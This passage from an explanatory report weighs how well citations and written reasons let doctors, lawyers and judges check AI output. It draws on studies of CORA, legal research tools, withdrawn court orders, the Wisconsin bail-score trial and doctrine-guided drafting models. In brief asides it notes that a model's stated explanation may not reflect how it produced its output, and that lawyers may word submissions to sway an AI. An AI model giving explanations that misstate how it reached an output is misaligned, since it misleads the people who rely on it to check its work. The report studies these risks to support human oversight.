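Physicians had reason to give weight to a citation that seemed supportive. When only one of the two was right, the physician or CORA, it was CORA 84% of the time if the physician had judged a citation supportive and 67% of the time otherwise. But these ratings couldn't separate the 23 cases in which CORA was wrong from the 121 in which it was right.

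The resistance rates come from very few decisions. Their confidence intervals (17% to 53% and 79% to 100%) don't overlap, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but its size is uncertain.

The physicians also judged the support themselves, after seeing CORA's answer, and the researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random. Physicians who already doubted their own answers may have rated the citations more generously and changed their answers more readily, in which case their doubt, rather than the citations, would explain part of the difference. No group saw CORA's answers without citations. Chanda and colleagues propose an experiment that pairs right and wrong answers with passages that support them, contradict them or only share their topic, and with no passages.

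CORA may do worse in a clinic. The study used only the 45.5% of questions for which the system had judged its search results sufficient. Physicians in the study also had to rate every source before continuing, whereas a busy doctor may see that an answer has links and not open them. Chanda and colleagues cite research in which citations raised people's trust in an answer even when the citations were random.

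### How a real source can support a wrong answer

Chanda and colleagues point out that a source can concern the right disease and drug but lack the evidence that makes the answer correct. Suppose a system recommends isotretinoin for a pregnant woman with severe acne and cites a guideline that calls it highly effective for severe acne. The guideline is genuine and the statement is true, but isotretinoin can cause serious birth defects, so doctors avoid it in pregnancy. A dermatologist would know this, but with a rarer disease, the doctor may not know which fact is missing from the passage.

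In law, a cited source may be out of date. When Magesh and colleagues asked LexisNexis's Lexis+ AI about the standard for judging abortion restrictions, it gave the standard from *Planned Parenthood v. Casey*, which the US Supreme Court had overruled in 2022. LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) recounts another example from the same research, in which Lexis+ AI described a rule as good law and linked to the case that had overruled it. The link would have reassured a lawyer who didn't open it, even though reading the case could have revealed the mistake.

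Search by similarity makes such errors likely because a case and the later case that overrules it discuss the same issue in much the same words. Magesh and colleagues note that a rule may also apply only in certain places or under special conditions, which textual similarity doesn't show.

A false assumption in the question can also lead to a wrong answer. When the researchers asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI named a real case by a different judge, with a working link.

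### How often legal research tools are wrong

In 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools on more than 200 questions. The tools gave false information, or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement, between 17% and 33% of the time. According to LLRX, the companies disputed the findings and have since released new products.

Later results vary with the task. In Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), three specialized legal tools and ChatGPT answered 200 US legal questions with 78% to 81% accuracy. Their overall scores, which also counted source quality, were 74% to 78%, compared with 69% for lawyers working without generative AI. Scores were 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction. But Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* points out that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI also lets companies withdraw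 their products before publication, which could make the results look better.

Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems on questions about the GDPR and Luxembourg's civil law. Each system combined one of two search methods with one of four language models, all now dated. Between 8% and 48% of answers contained at least one claim that the evidence contradicted or didn't support.

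One of the best systems, which used GPT-5, made about 18 claims in each answer about the GDPR. On average, only 1.5% of the claims in an answer were faulty, but 20% of the answers contained at least one faulty claim. A lawyer would have to check every claim in each answer, and would find nothing wrong in four answers out of five.

The exact rates are doubtful. Das and colleagues also report a stricter rate that counts only contradicted claims. By their definition, the stricter rate can't be higher than the main rate, but it is higher for four of the eight systems on the civil-law questions.

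### Laws missing from the answer

*Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) measured how often tools miss relevant law by comparing their answers to 1,647 yes-or-no questions with a survey by federal government attorneys. Each question was about whether a particular US state had a particular rule on unemployment insurance.

| Tool | Overall accuracy | Share of the listed rules it found | Share of the rules it reported that were on the list |
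|---|---|---|---|
| Westlaw AI | 58% | 91% | 50% |
| Lexis+ AI | 64% | 29% | 69% |

A lawyer can often find a false statement by opening the link cited for it. For example, Westlaw AI stated that Alaska could deduct food stamp debts from unemployment benefits, but cited unrelated sections of the law. An omission is harder to find because there is no link to check. Lexis+ AI left Alabama out of its answer to the same question, although Alabama has such a law.

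The attorneys also missed some laws, despite spending more than six months on their survey. STARA, a research tool that some of the same researchers had helped develop, found five states with self-employment programmes, or laws authorizing them, that the survey had missed. Correcting for such gaps raised STARA's accuracy from 83% to 92%. The researchers did not make the same corrections for the commercial tools, so those tools' scores in the table may be too low.

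### Invented and misused citations in court

In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) identified more than 1,000 court filings with fabricated citations. They also asked eight ChatGPT models, released from late 2023 to late 2025, to draft legal documents. The share of citations that were invented or had the wrong case name fell from about 25% to 1.2% in mid-2024, but was 6.6% for GPT-5.1.

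Citations to real cases can also mislead a court. In April 2026 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, criticized a lawyer whose staff had used Westlaw's CoCounsel to prepare briefs (opinion excerpted on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026). The cited authorities were real, but the briefs attributed quotations to them that they did not contain and misrepresented what two of the cases had decided. According to LLRX, the court held that citing real authorities "does not absolve" the lawyer, who had left the checking to staff.

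Liu and colleagues report that lawyers have told courts they didn't have time to check citations. Court filings can't show how often lawyers do check, because a lawyer who finds and removes an invented case leaves no public trace.

### Two withdrawn court orders

Two US federal judges withdrew orders in July 2025 after lawyers pointed out errors. Senator Chuck Grassley (2025) listed the problems in one order, a ruling by Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey in a securities case. According to the defence lawyers, it attributed to the defendants two statements they had not made and included quotations that weren't in the cited cases. It also reported that courts had refused to dismiss cases that they had dismissed. The defence lawyers wrote to the court about three weeks after the ruling.

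Neals (2025) replied that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research, against the judge's policy. Staff had then published an early draft by mistake, before it had gone through the usual levels of review and a software check of its citations.

Judge Henry Wingate (2025) of Mississippi gave a similar account. A law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help draft a temporary restraining order, and the court published the draft without the normal review. Wingate called this "a lapse in human oversight". According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in the two orders also included misquoted state law and references to people not involved in the case.

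The judges themselves said that the full review never took place. These cases therefore show that a court can skip the check, but not how well the check works when someone does it.

Neals replaced a spoken ban on using AI for research and drafting with a written one. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft, with a printed copy of each cited case attached. The printouts prove that the cases exist and make a false quotation easy to find, but they don't show the judge which cases the draft left out.

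### Can software make the check quicker?

JudgmentLens is a program for people without legal training that links explanations of a court judgment to the relevant passages in the original. In *JudgmentLens*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the program with 16 people. They finished their tasks faster and found them less demanding than with an ordinary PDF, but their measured understanding did not reliably differ. The physicians who used CORA also saw the relevant sentences highlighted, but they still often accepted wrong answers that seemed to have support.

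AI can also check the citations. Liu and colleagues planted errors in excerpts from legal briefs and gave AI agents access to a free database of court opinions. With GPT-5, their agent found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of its warnings were correct. Claude Code, a commercial agent running Opus 4.8, found fewer errors (62.8%), but 76.1% of its warnings were correct. About a quarter of the citations in the full dataset contained errors, so a larger share of the warnings would be false in a careful lawyer's brief, where errors are rarer.

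GPT-5 found 95.2% of the altered quotations and 83.2% of the misstated rulings. It found only 52.8% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack the official page numbers. These databases also have gaps, and GPT-5 wrongly flagged 25% of the 132 correct citations that a database lookup couldn't find, while the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9%. The database also doesn't record whether later courts have overruled a case, so an agent that relied on it alone could confirm a quotation from a case that is no longer good law.

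Omissions are easier to find when the source is a single document. *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions* (2026) describes a tool that flags missing facts and unsupported claims in summaries of depositions, the records of sworn testimony taken before a trial. A program can compare such a summary with the whole transcript, but a contrary case or drug interaction that a recommendation overlooks could be anywhere in the legal or medical literature.

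### What a citation makes cheap to check

A working link to a trusted database shows within seconds that a source exists. Checking whether the source supports a claim also takes fairly little work if the link leads to the exact passage, but the work adds up when an answer contains 18 claims.

Judging whether the source applies takes more knowledge. A citation helps if the answer also states the rule's conditions and the facts that meet them, as the apixaban explanation did. A reviewer given only a link has to find the conditions and exceptions, and may need to search for later changes.

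Citations reveal almost no contrary authority. The reviewer has to search for it independently, which can take as long as researching the question without AI. Software can already catch many invented cases and false quotations. As it improves, a larger share of the remaining errors will probably involve sources that don't apply or evidence that was left out, which a citation is least likely to expose.

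In court, opposing lawyers have a strong reason to look for these errors, and in New Jersey the defence found the false quotations. A doctor reading a cited recommendation usually has no opponent to search for the missing study.

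## What can a judge check, and how have judges used algorithmic recommendations?

The reasons in a court ruling are part of the decision, and appeal courts examine them, whereas a patient benefits from the right antibiotic even if the doctor chose it for a bad reason. Suppose a tenant sues over a broken boiler, and a program drafts a ruling in the tenant's favour. The lease makes the landlord responsible for the heating, which is enough to decide the case, but the draft states that landlords must repair the heating whatever the lease says. The tenant wins either way, but in many countries a higher court's reasons bind lower courts, so the broader rule could decide thousands of later disputes.

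A judge therefore has to check the reasons in a draft even when its result is right. The judge can do much of this by comparing the stated facts with the evidence, reading the cited law and seeing whether the conclusion follows. Each side's lawyers also have an incentive to point out mistakes that hurt their client. But if a case depends on whether a landlord acted within a "reasonable" time, the judge can't look up the answer.

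A risk score is closer to a diagnosis because it predicts something that will either happen or not. Most of the evidence from real courts is about these scores.

### The duty to give reasons

In Europe, judges' duty to give reasons comes from the right to a fair trial, which is guaranteed by the European Convention on Human Rights (Article 6) and the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights (Article 47). Neither article mentions reasons, but the European Court of Human Rights and the Court of Justice of the EU treat them as part of that right. Judges must answer the arguments that could decide the case, though not every argument the parties raise. How much they must write depends on the case, and an appeal court can sometimes just endorse the lower court's reasoning.

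Reasons show the losing side that the judge considered its arguments and help it decide whether to appeal. They also make arbitrary decisions harder to hide. Judges who know that others will read their reasons may think more carefully and rely less on intuition.

The European minimum is fairly weak, however, because it requires a judgment to contain reasons but doesn't test whether they are correct. A language model can write reasons that look adequate for almost any result. Some countries, such as Brazil and Mexico, require more detailed reasoning.

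One proposal is to widen the duty for judges who use AI. They would have to disclose:

- which system and version they used, at what stage and why;
- the system's known limits and biases;
- how its output influenced the ruling, and whether it changed their first view of the case;
- which passages a language model wrote, and in response to what prompts;
- how they checked the output.

They would also have to explain how the system works in general and, where necessary, why it gave this particular output.

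Disclosing the judge's first view could be especially useful, because courts don't normally record it and nobody can calculate adoption and resistance rates without it. A note written at the time would be more reliable than the judge's memory. Marking the machine-written passages would show the parties where to look for invented citations.

Technical explanations are less promising. A judge could attach the published points table for a simple risk score, but few judges could explain why a language model's output favored one argument over another, and the explanation the model generates may not reflect how it produced that output. Long technical passages could also make it harder for the parties to find the reasons that matter to them. The extra work might take as much time as the system saved, and stricter standards could lead to more appeals. In Brazil and Mexico, parties often appeal only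 because they disagree with the reasoning.

### A randomized trial in Wisconsin

In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2020) describe what they believe was the first randomized trial of how algorithmic risk scores affect judges' decisions. The trial, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor score from the shoplifting example.

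Court staff calculated the PSA for every case, but gave it to the judge only if the case number ended in an even digit. In those cases, the judge received a printout with the scores, a recommendation, and the age and criminal history they were based on. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the incident. The lawyers sometimes added information about the defendant's job, family and ties to the area.

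The judge mainly chose between a signature bond, a written promise to return to court, and cash bail, which defendants must deposit before they can go free. The trial ran for about 30 months from mid-2017. The analyses so far cover 1,891 cases, about 40% of the total.

The percentages below come from the counts in a later analysis of the trial, by Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*

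| | Judge did not see the PSA | Judge saw the PSA |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Judge imposed cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |
| Judge's decision matched the recommendation | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Judge imposed cash bail when the PSA recommended it | 43.3% | 51.6% |
| Judge chose a signature bond when the PSA recommended it | 85.1% | 88.6% |

Seeing the PSA brought the judge's decisions slightly closer to its recommendations, but hardly changed the overall share of defendants who had to deposit cash. Agreement is a poor measure of influence. The table shows that the judge and the PSA agreed in about three quarters of the cases where the judge saw it, but they would have agreed in most of those anyway.

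### Counting errors that nobody can see

To find out whether the PSA improved decisions, the researchers needed to know how each defendant would have behaved on a signature bond. They could observe this only for defendants who got one, not for those who stayed in jail because they couldn't pay cash bail. Even defendants who paid may have returned to court only to get their money back.

Randomization solves part of this problem. Suppose each group contains 1,000 defendants, and N of them would cause no trouble on a signature bond. Nobody knows N, but it should be about the same in both groups because defendants were assigned at random. The judge gives signature bonds to 550 of those N defendants in one group and 570 in the other. The judge has therefore imposed unnecessary cash bail on N − 550 people in the first group and N − 570 in the second. Neither number is known, but the difference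 is 20 whatever N is.

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this method to compare two kinds of error: unnecessary cash bail, and signature bonds for people who then missed court or committed an offence. Showing the judge the PSA did not significantly change the number of errors for missed court dates, new offences or new violent offences, or for either sex or either racial group in the analysis. Imai and colleagues had found tentative signs that the PSA made the judge more lenient towards women and stricter towards high-risk men.

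The trial may understate the PSA's influence. The judge saw it in about half the cases and may have learned from these to estimate it in the others, which would make the two groups more alike. The analysis included only each person's first case to try to limit such effects. The trial also can't provide a resistance rate, because the judge recorded no decision before seeing the PSA and the method doesn't identify which individual decisions were wrong.

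### Would the algorithm have done better alone?

No defendant in the trial had their bail decided by the PSA alone, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could only calculate a range for how it would have performed. They found that automatically following its recommendations would have led to substantially more unnecessary cash bail, without significantly reducing the number of people who got a signature bond and then caused trouble.

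Which approach is better depends on how serious each error is. For missed court dates, the analysis favours the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed date. For violent offences, it favours the judge if unnecessary cash bail is at least 0.35 times as bad as a signature bond followed by violence. Below these values, the data didn't show which was better.

The scores may have been accurate despite this result. As in other counties, a local formula turned them into a recommendation. In Dane County, the formula recommended cash bail in about 36% of cases, whereas the judge imposed it in about 25%. A more lenient formula would have led to less unnecessary cash bail with the same scores.

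The researchers also gave the PSA's inputs to Llama 3, an older language model, and asked it to choose between cash bail and release. It also would have imposed unnecessary cash bail much more often than the judge did.

Ben-Michael and colleagues then looked for the best rule, using only the PSA's own scores, for when to show the PSA to the judge. The best rule was to show it only for defendants with fairly high scores and a warning flag for violence, but this would have reduced the error rate by only about one percentage point.

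### When judges depart from a score

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), in *Man and Machine*, review research on risk scores in criminal courts, most of it American. They conclude that the scores have had modest effects at most, and that judges often override them. (They report that judges in Dane County followed the PSA 70% of the time when they had it, but that is the figure for cases in which the judge did not see it.)

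An override helps only if the judge knows something useful that the score leaves out. One study in the review, by Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, compared the bail decisions of 62 judges with an algorithm's recommendations. Some of the judges did better than the algorithm. The researchers then collected details from the case files that the algorithm had not used. The better judges used details that mattered, and were less likely to release defendants whose cases had aggravating circumstances or involved violence against an adult. The worse judges also used extra details, but they were more likely to jail people for having an out-of-state address, which did little to predict misconduct. With only 62 judges, this evidence is only suggestive.

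In Virginia, a scoring tool introduced in 2003 identifies low-risk offenders who could receive an alternative to prison. Stevenson and Doleac found that judges often departed from its advice. Age, marital status and employment were associated with more lenient departures, and being Black was associated with longer sentences. The tool's influence declined over time. A simulation suggested that always following its advice would have led to fewer and shorter prison sentences and slightly more reoffending. But the simulation assumed that people in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score, which may be wrong if judges had good reasons for imprisoning them.

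Judges can also make systematic mistakes without any algorithm. Kleinberg and colleagues found that judges released defendants with an estimated 75% risk of misconduct almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Judges tended to be too lenient with high-risk defendants facing minor charges and too strict with low-risk defendants facing serious ones. An explanation that separated the current charge from the defendant's record might help a judge notice these mistakes, but none of these studies tested such an explanation.

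Dyevre and Shahvaroughi write that the evidence doesn't suggest judges rely too much on algorithmic recommendations, and that it should ease fears of automation bias. This is reasonable for the scores courts have used so far. But frequent overrides don't show that judges reject the recommendations they should reject. A score from 1 to 6 also contains no argument, so judges' resistance to such scores is weak evidence of how they would respond to a well-written draft ruling.

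### Does visible reasoning crowd out what people know?

There is very little research in which judges see a recommendation with written reasons. The closest experiments involve other people and other decisions.

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, asked 752 online participants to decide which job applicants an imaginary company should hire. In the first 20 rounds, the participants and the AI both saw ratings of each applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, the participants also saw a rating for personality, and the researchers told them that the AI didn't have it. A formula that used all three ratings determined the right answers. In every round, participants decided alone, then saw the AI's recommendation and decided again. Some also saw a brief or extensive version of the AI's reasoning.

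| | No reasoning | Brief reasoning | Extensive reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI when both had the same information | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI when only the participant knew the personality rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Gain in accuracy from knowing the personality rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

Participants who saw the AI's reasoning agreed with it more often, even when they knew the AI lacked the most important fact, and they gained less from knowing that fact themselves. Neither shortening the reasoning nor having participants decide alone first clearly helped. "Crowds out" is a strong description, though, since participants who saw reasoning still got more than four fifths of the benefit of knowing the fact.

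*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane and Boussioux, 2025) describes the other experiment, in which 228 evaluators screened 48 entries in an innovation challenge at MIT. They worked alone, with an AI recommendation, or with a recommendation and a written rationale, and made 3,002 decisions in total. Lane and colleagues report that evaluators screened better with either kind of AI help than without it. The rationale made evaluators follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions further. It may also have led them to reject more of the promising but unconventional entries.

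Like the hiring participants, judges often have information that a system lacks. In Dane County, the PSA did not include the police account or the defendant's family ties. If persuasive reasoning led judges to give such facts less weight, they would lose part of their advantage over the algorithm.

But these experiments are weak evidence of how large the effect would be in court. The hiring participants had no expertise, earned 7.5 cents for each right answer and applied an invented formula. The evaluators had to screen many entries quickly. A judge has legal training, hears from both sides and must defend the decision in public. These differences could make the effect smaller for judges, although a busy bail court may be closer to rapid screening than a full trial is. Chen and colleagues also point out that experts might be more easily persuaded by reasoning that uses the authoritative language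 of their field.

### Can legal doctrine discipline a language model?

Some courts already use programs that draft rulings. In *Can Doctrine Harness Silicon Law Clerks?*, Engel, Hermstrüwer and Kruse (2026) cite daily use in Shenzhen, China, and German programs for mass claims by airline passengers and diesel car owners. A judge is supposed to check each draft but may be too busy to check it thoroughly. Engel and colleagues therefore asked whether language models produce better rulings if they have to reason using legal doctrine, the tests and principles courts have developed for applying a law.

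Researchers gave seven models, or versions of models, the European Court of Human Rights' summaries of the facts in 13 cases about freedom of assembly. The models predicted whether the court would find a violation and wrote a justification for each prediction. The researchers varied what else the models received.

| What the model received besides the facts | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 73% |
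| The court's four-stage test, with instructions to use it | 75% |
| Relevant passages from the court's guide to its case law | 80% |
| A structured map of the legal tests, questions and precedents | 87% |
| The passages and the map, separately | 90% |
| The passages and the map, combined into an outline for the ruling | 96% |

Telling the models to follow the doctrinal test made no significant difference, but giving them legal material did. Requiring drafts to use doctrinal language would therefore probably achieve little unless the system could also find the relevant law.

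The size of the gains is uncertain. With 13 cases, one case changes a model's score by almost 8 percentage points. Extra material also lowered some models' scores. GPT-5 with a high level of reasoning fell from 85% to 54% when it received the passages alone. Five of the seven models may have seen the actual rulings in training. The other two had not, but GPT-5 prepared the combined outlines for every model, so their results could still reflect GPT-5's memory of the cases.

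The quality of the written reasons was only a weak guide to whether the prediction was right. In a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong prediction, the right one would have the higher quality score about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Other language models did most of the scoring, so experienced judges might do better. But a judge shouldn't assume that a draft is correct because it goes through the proper stages and cites precedents.

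Engel and colleagues wanted to protect courts from ideological bias and from lawyers who word their submissions to influence the AI. Their experiment measured agreement with the court's rulings. It did not include a deliberately biased model or manipulative submissions, so it doesn't show whether doctrine would guard against either danger.

### Don't human judges rationalize too?

Human judges may not give faithful reasons for their decisions, so it may seem unfair to demand them from a machine. The legal realists, a school of American legal thinkers, argued that judges often decide on grounds other than the law and then justify the decision in legal terms. Some political scientists go further and argue that judges mainly follow their political preferences.

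Evidence suggests that judges' stated reasons are at least incomplete. In research that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite, judges setting bail claimed to weigh many factors, such as employment and local ties, but relied almost entirely on the prosecutor's recommendation. In an experiment on bail, a simple two-factor rule best described how about three quarters of the participants decided. US federal courts list up to 13 factors for deciding whether one trademark could be confused with another, but only two seemed to affect the results.

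The usual reply is that a judge's published reasons can be tested regardless of what led the judge to write them. An appeal court can compare the stated facts with the evidence and the stated rule with the law. If both are right and the conclusion follows, it may not matter that the judge first reached it by instinct. This reply is weaker when the judge has discretion, as is Fok and Weld's similar argument about verifiable answers.

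This reply also covers mistakes in the text of reasons that a machine wrote and a judge adopted. An appeal court can find a false quotation or a misread lease in a ruling no matter who drafted it. Human law clerks have long written drafts for judges to sign, so adopting someone else's words is not new for judges.

But the reply covers only the test that comes after the ruling. Having to write reasons can also test a decision before the judge issues it. A judge who leans towards the landlord may discover, while trying to justify this, that the lease favours the tenant. If a language model writes the reasons instead, it may produce a fluent argument for the landlord, and the judge may never notice the difficulty. As a precaution, the judge could also ask the model for the best ruling in the tenant's favour. If both drafts seem equally sound, the judge knows that the first draft's fluency was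 no reason to accept it.

Appeals may also be a weaker safeguard than the reply implies. Many losing parties don't appeal, and those who do can more easily challenge a mistake in the stated reasons than an influence the reasons omit. Engel and colleagues also note that a model, unlike a human judge, has no career or reputation to protect. If many courts used the same model, a hidden bias could affect far more cases than one judge's prejudice, and the appeal judges might be using that model too.

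For these reasons, the reply is convincing for a machine-written ruling only if the judge has checked the ruling closely enough to defend it without the machine's help. The public may not notice when this check is missing. In two experiments with 7,651 participants, Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* that people considered decisions by an algorithm alone less fair than decisions by a human. Overall, this difference disappeared when a human reviewed the algorithm's recommendation, even if the human barely examined it. Among Black liberals, human review removed only part of the difference.
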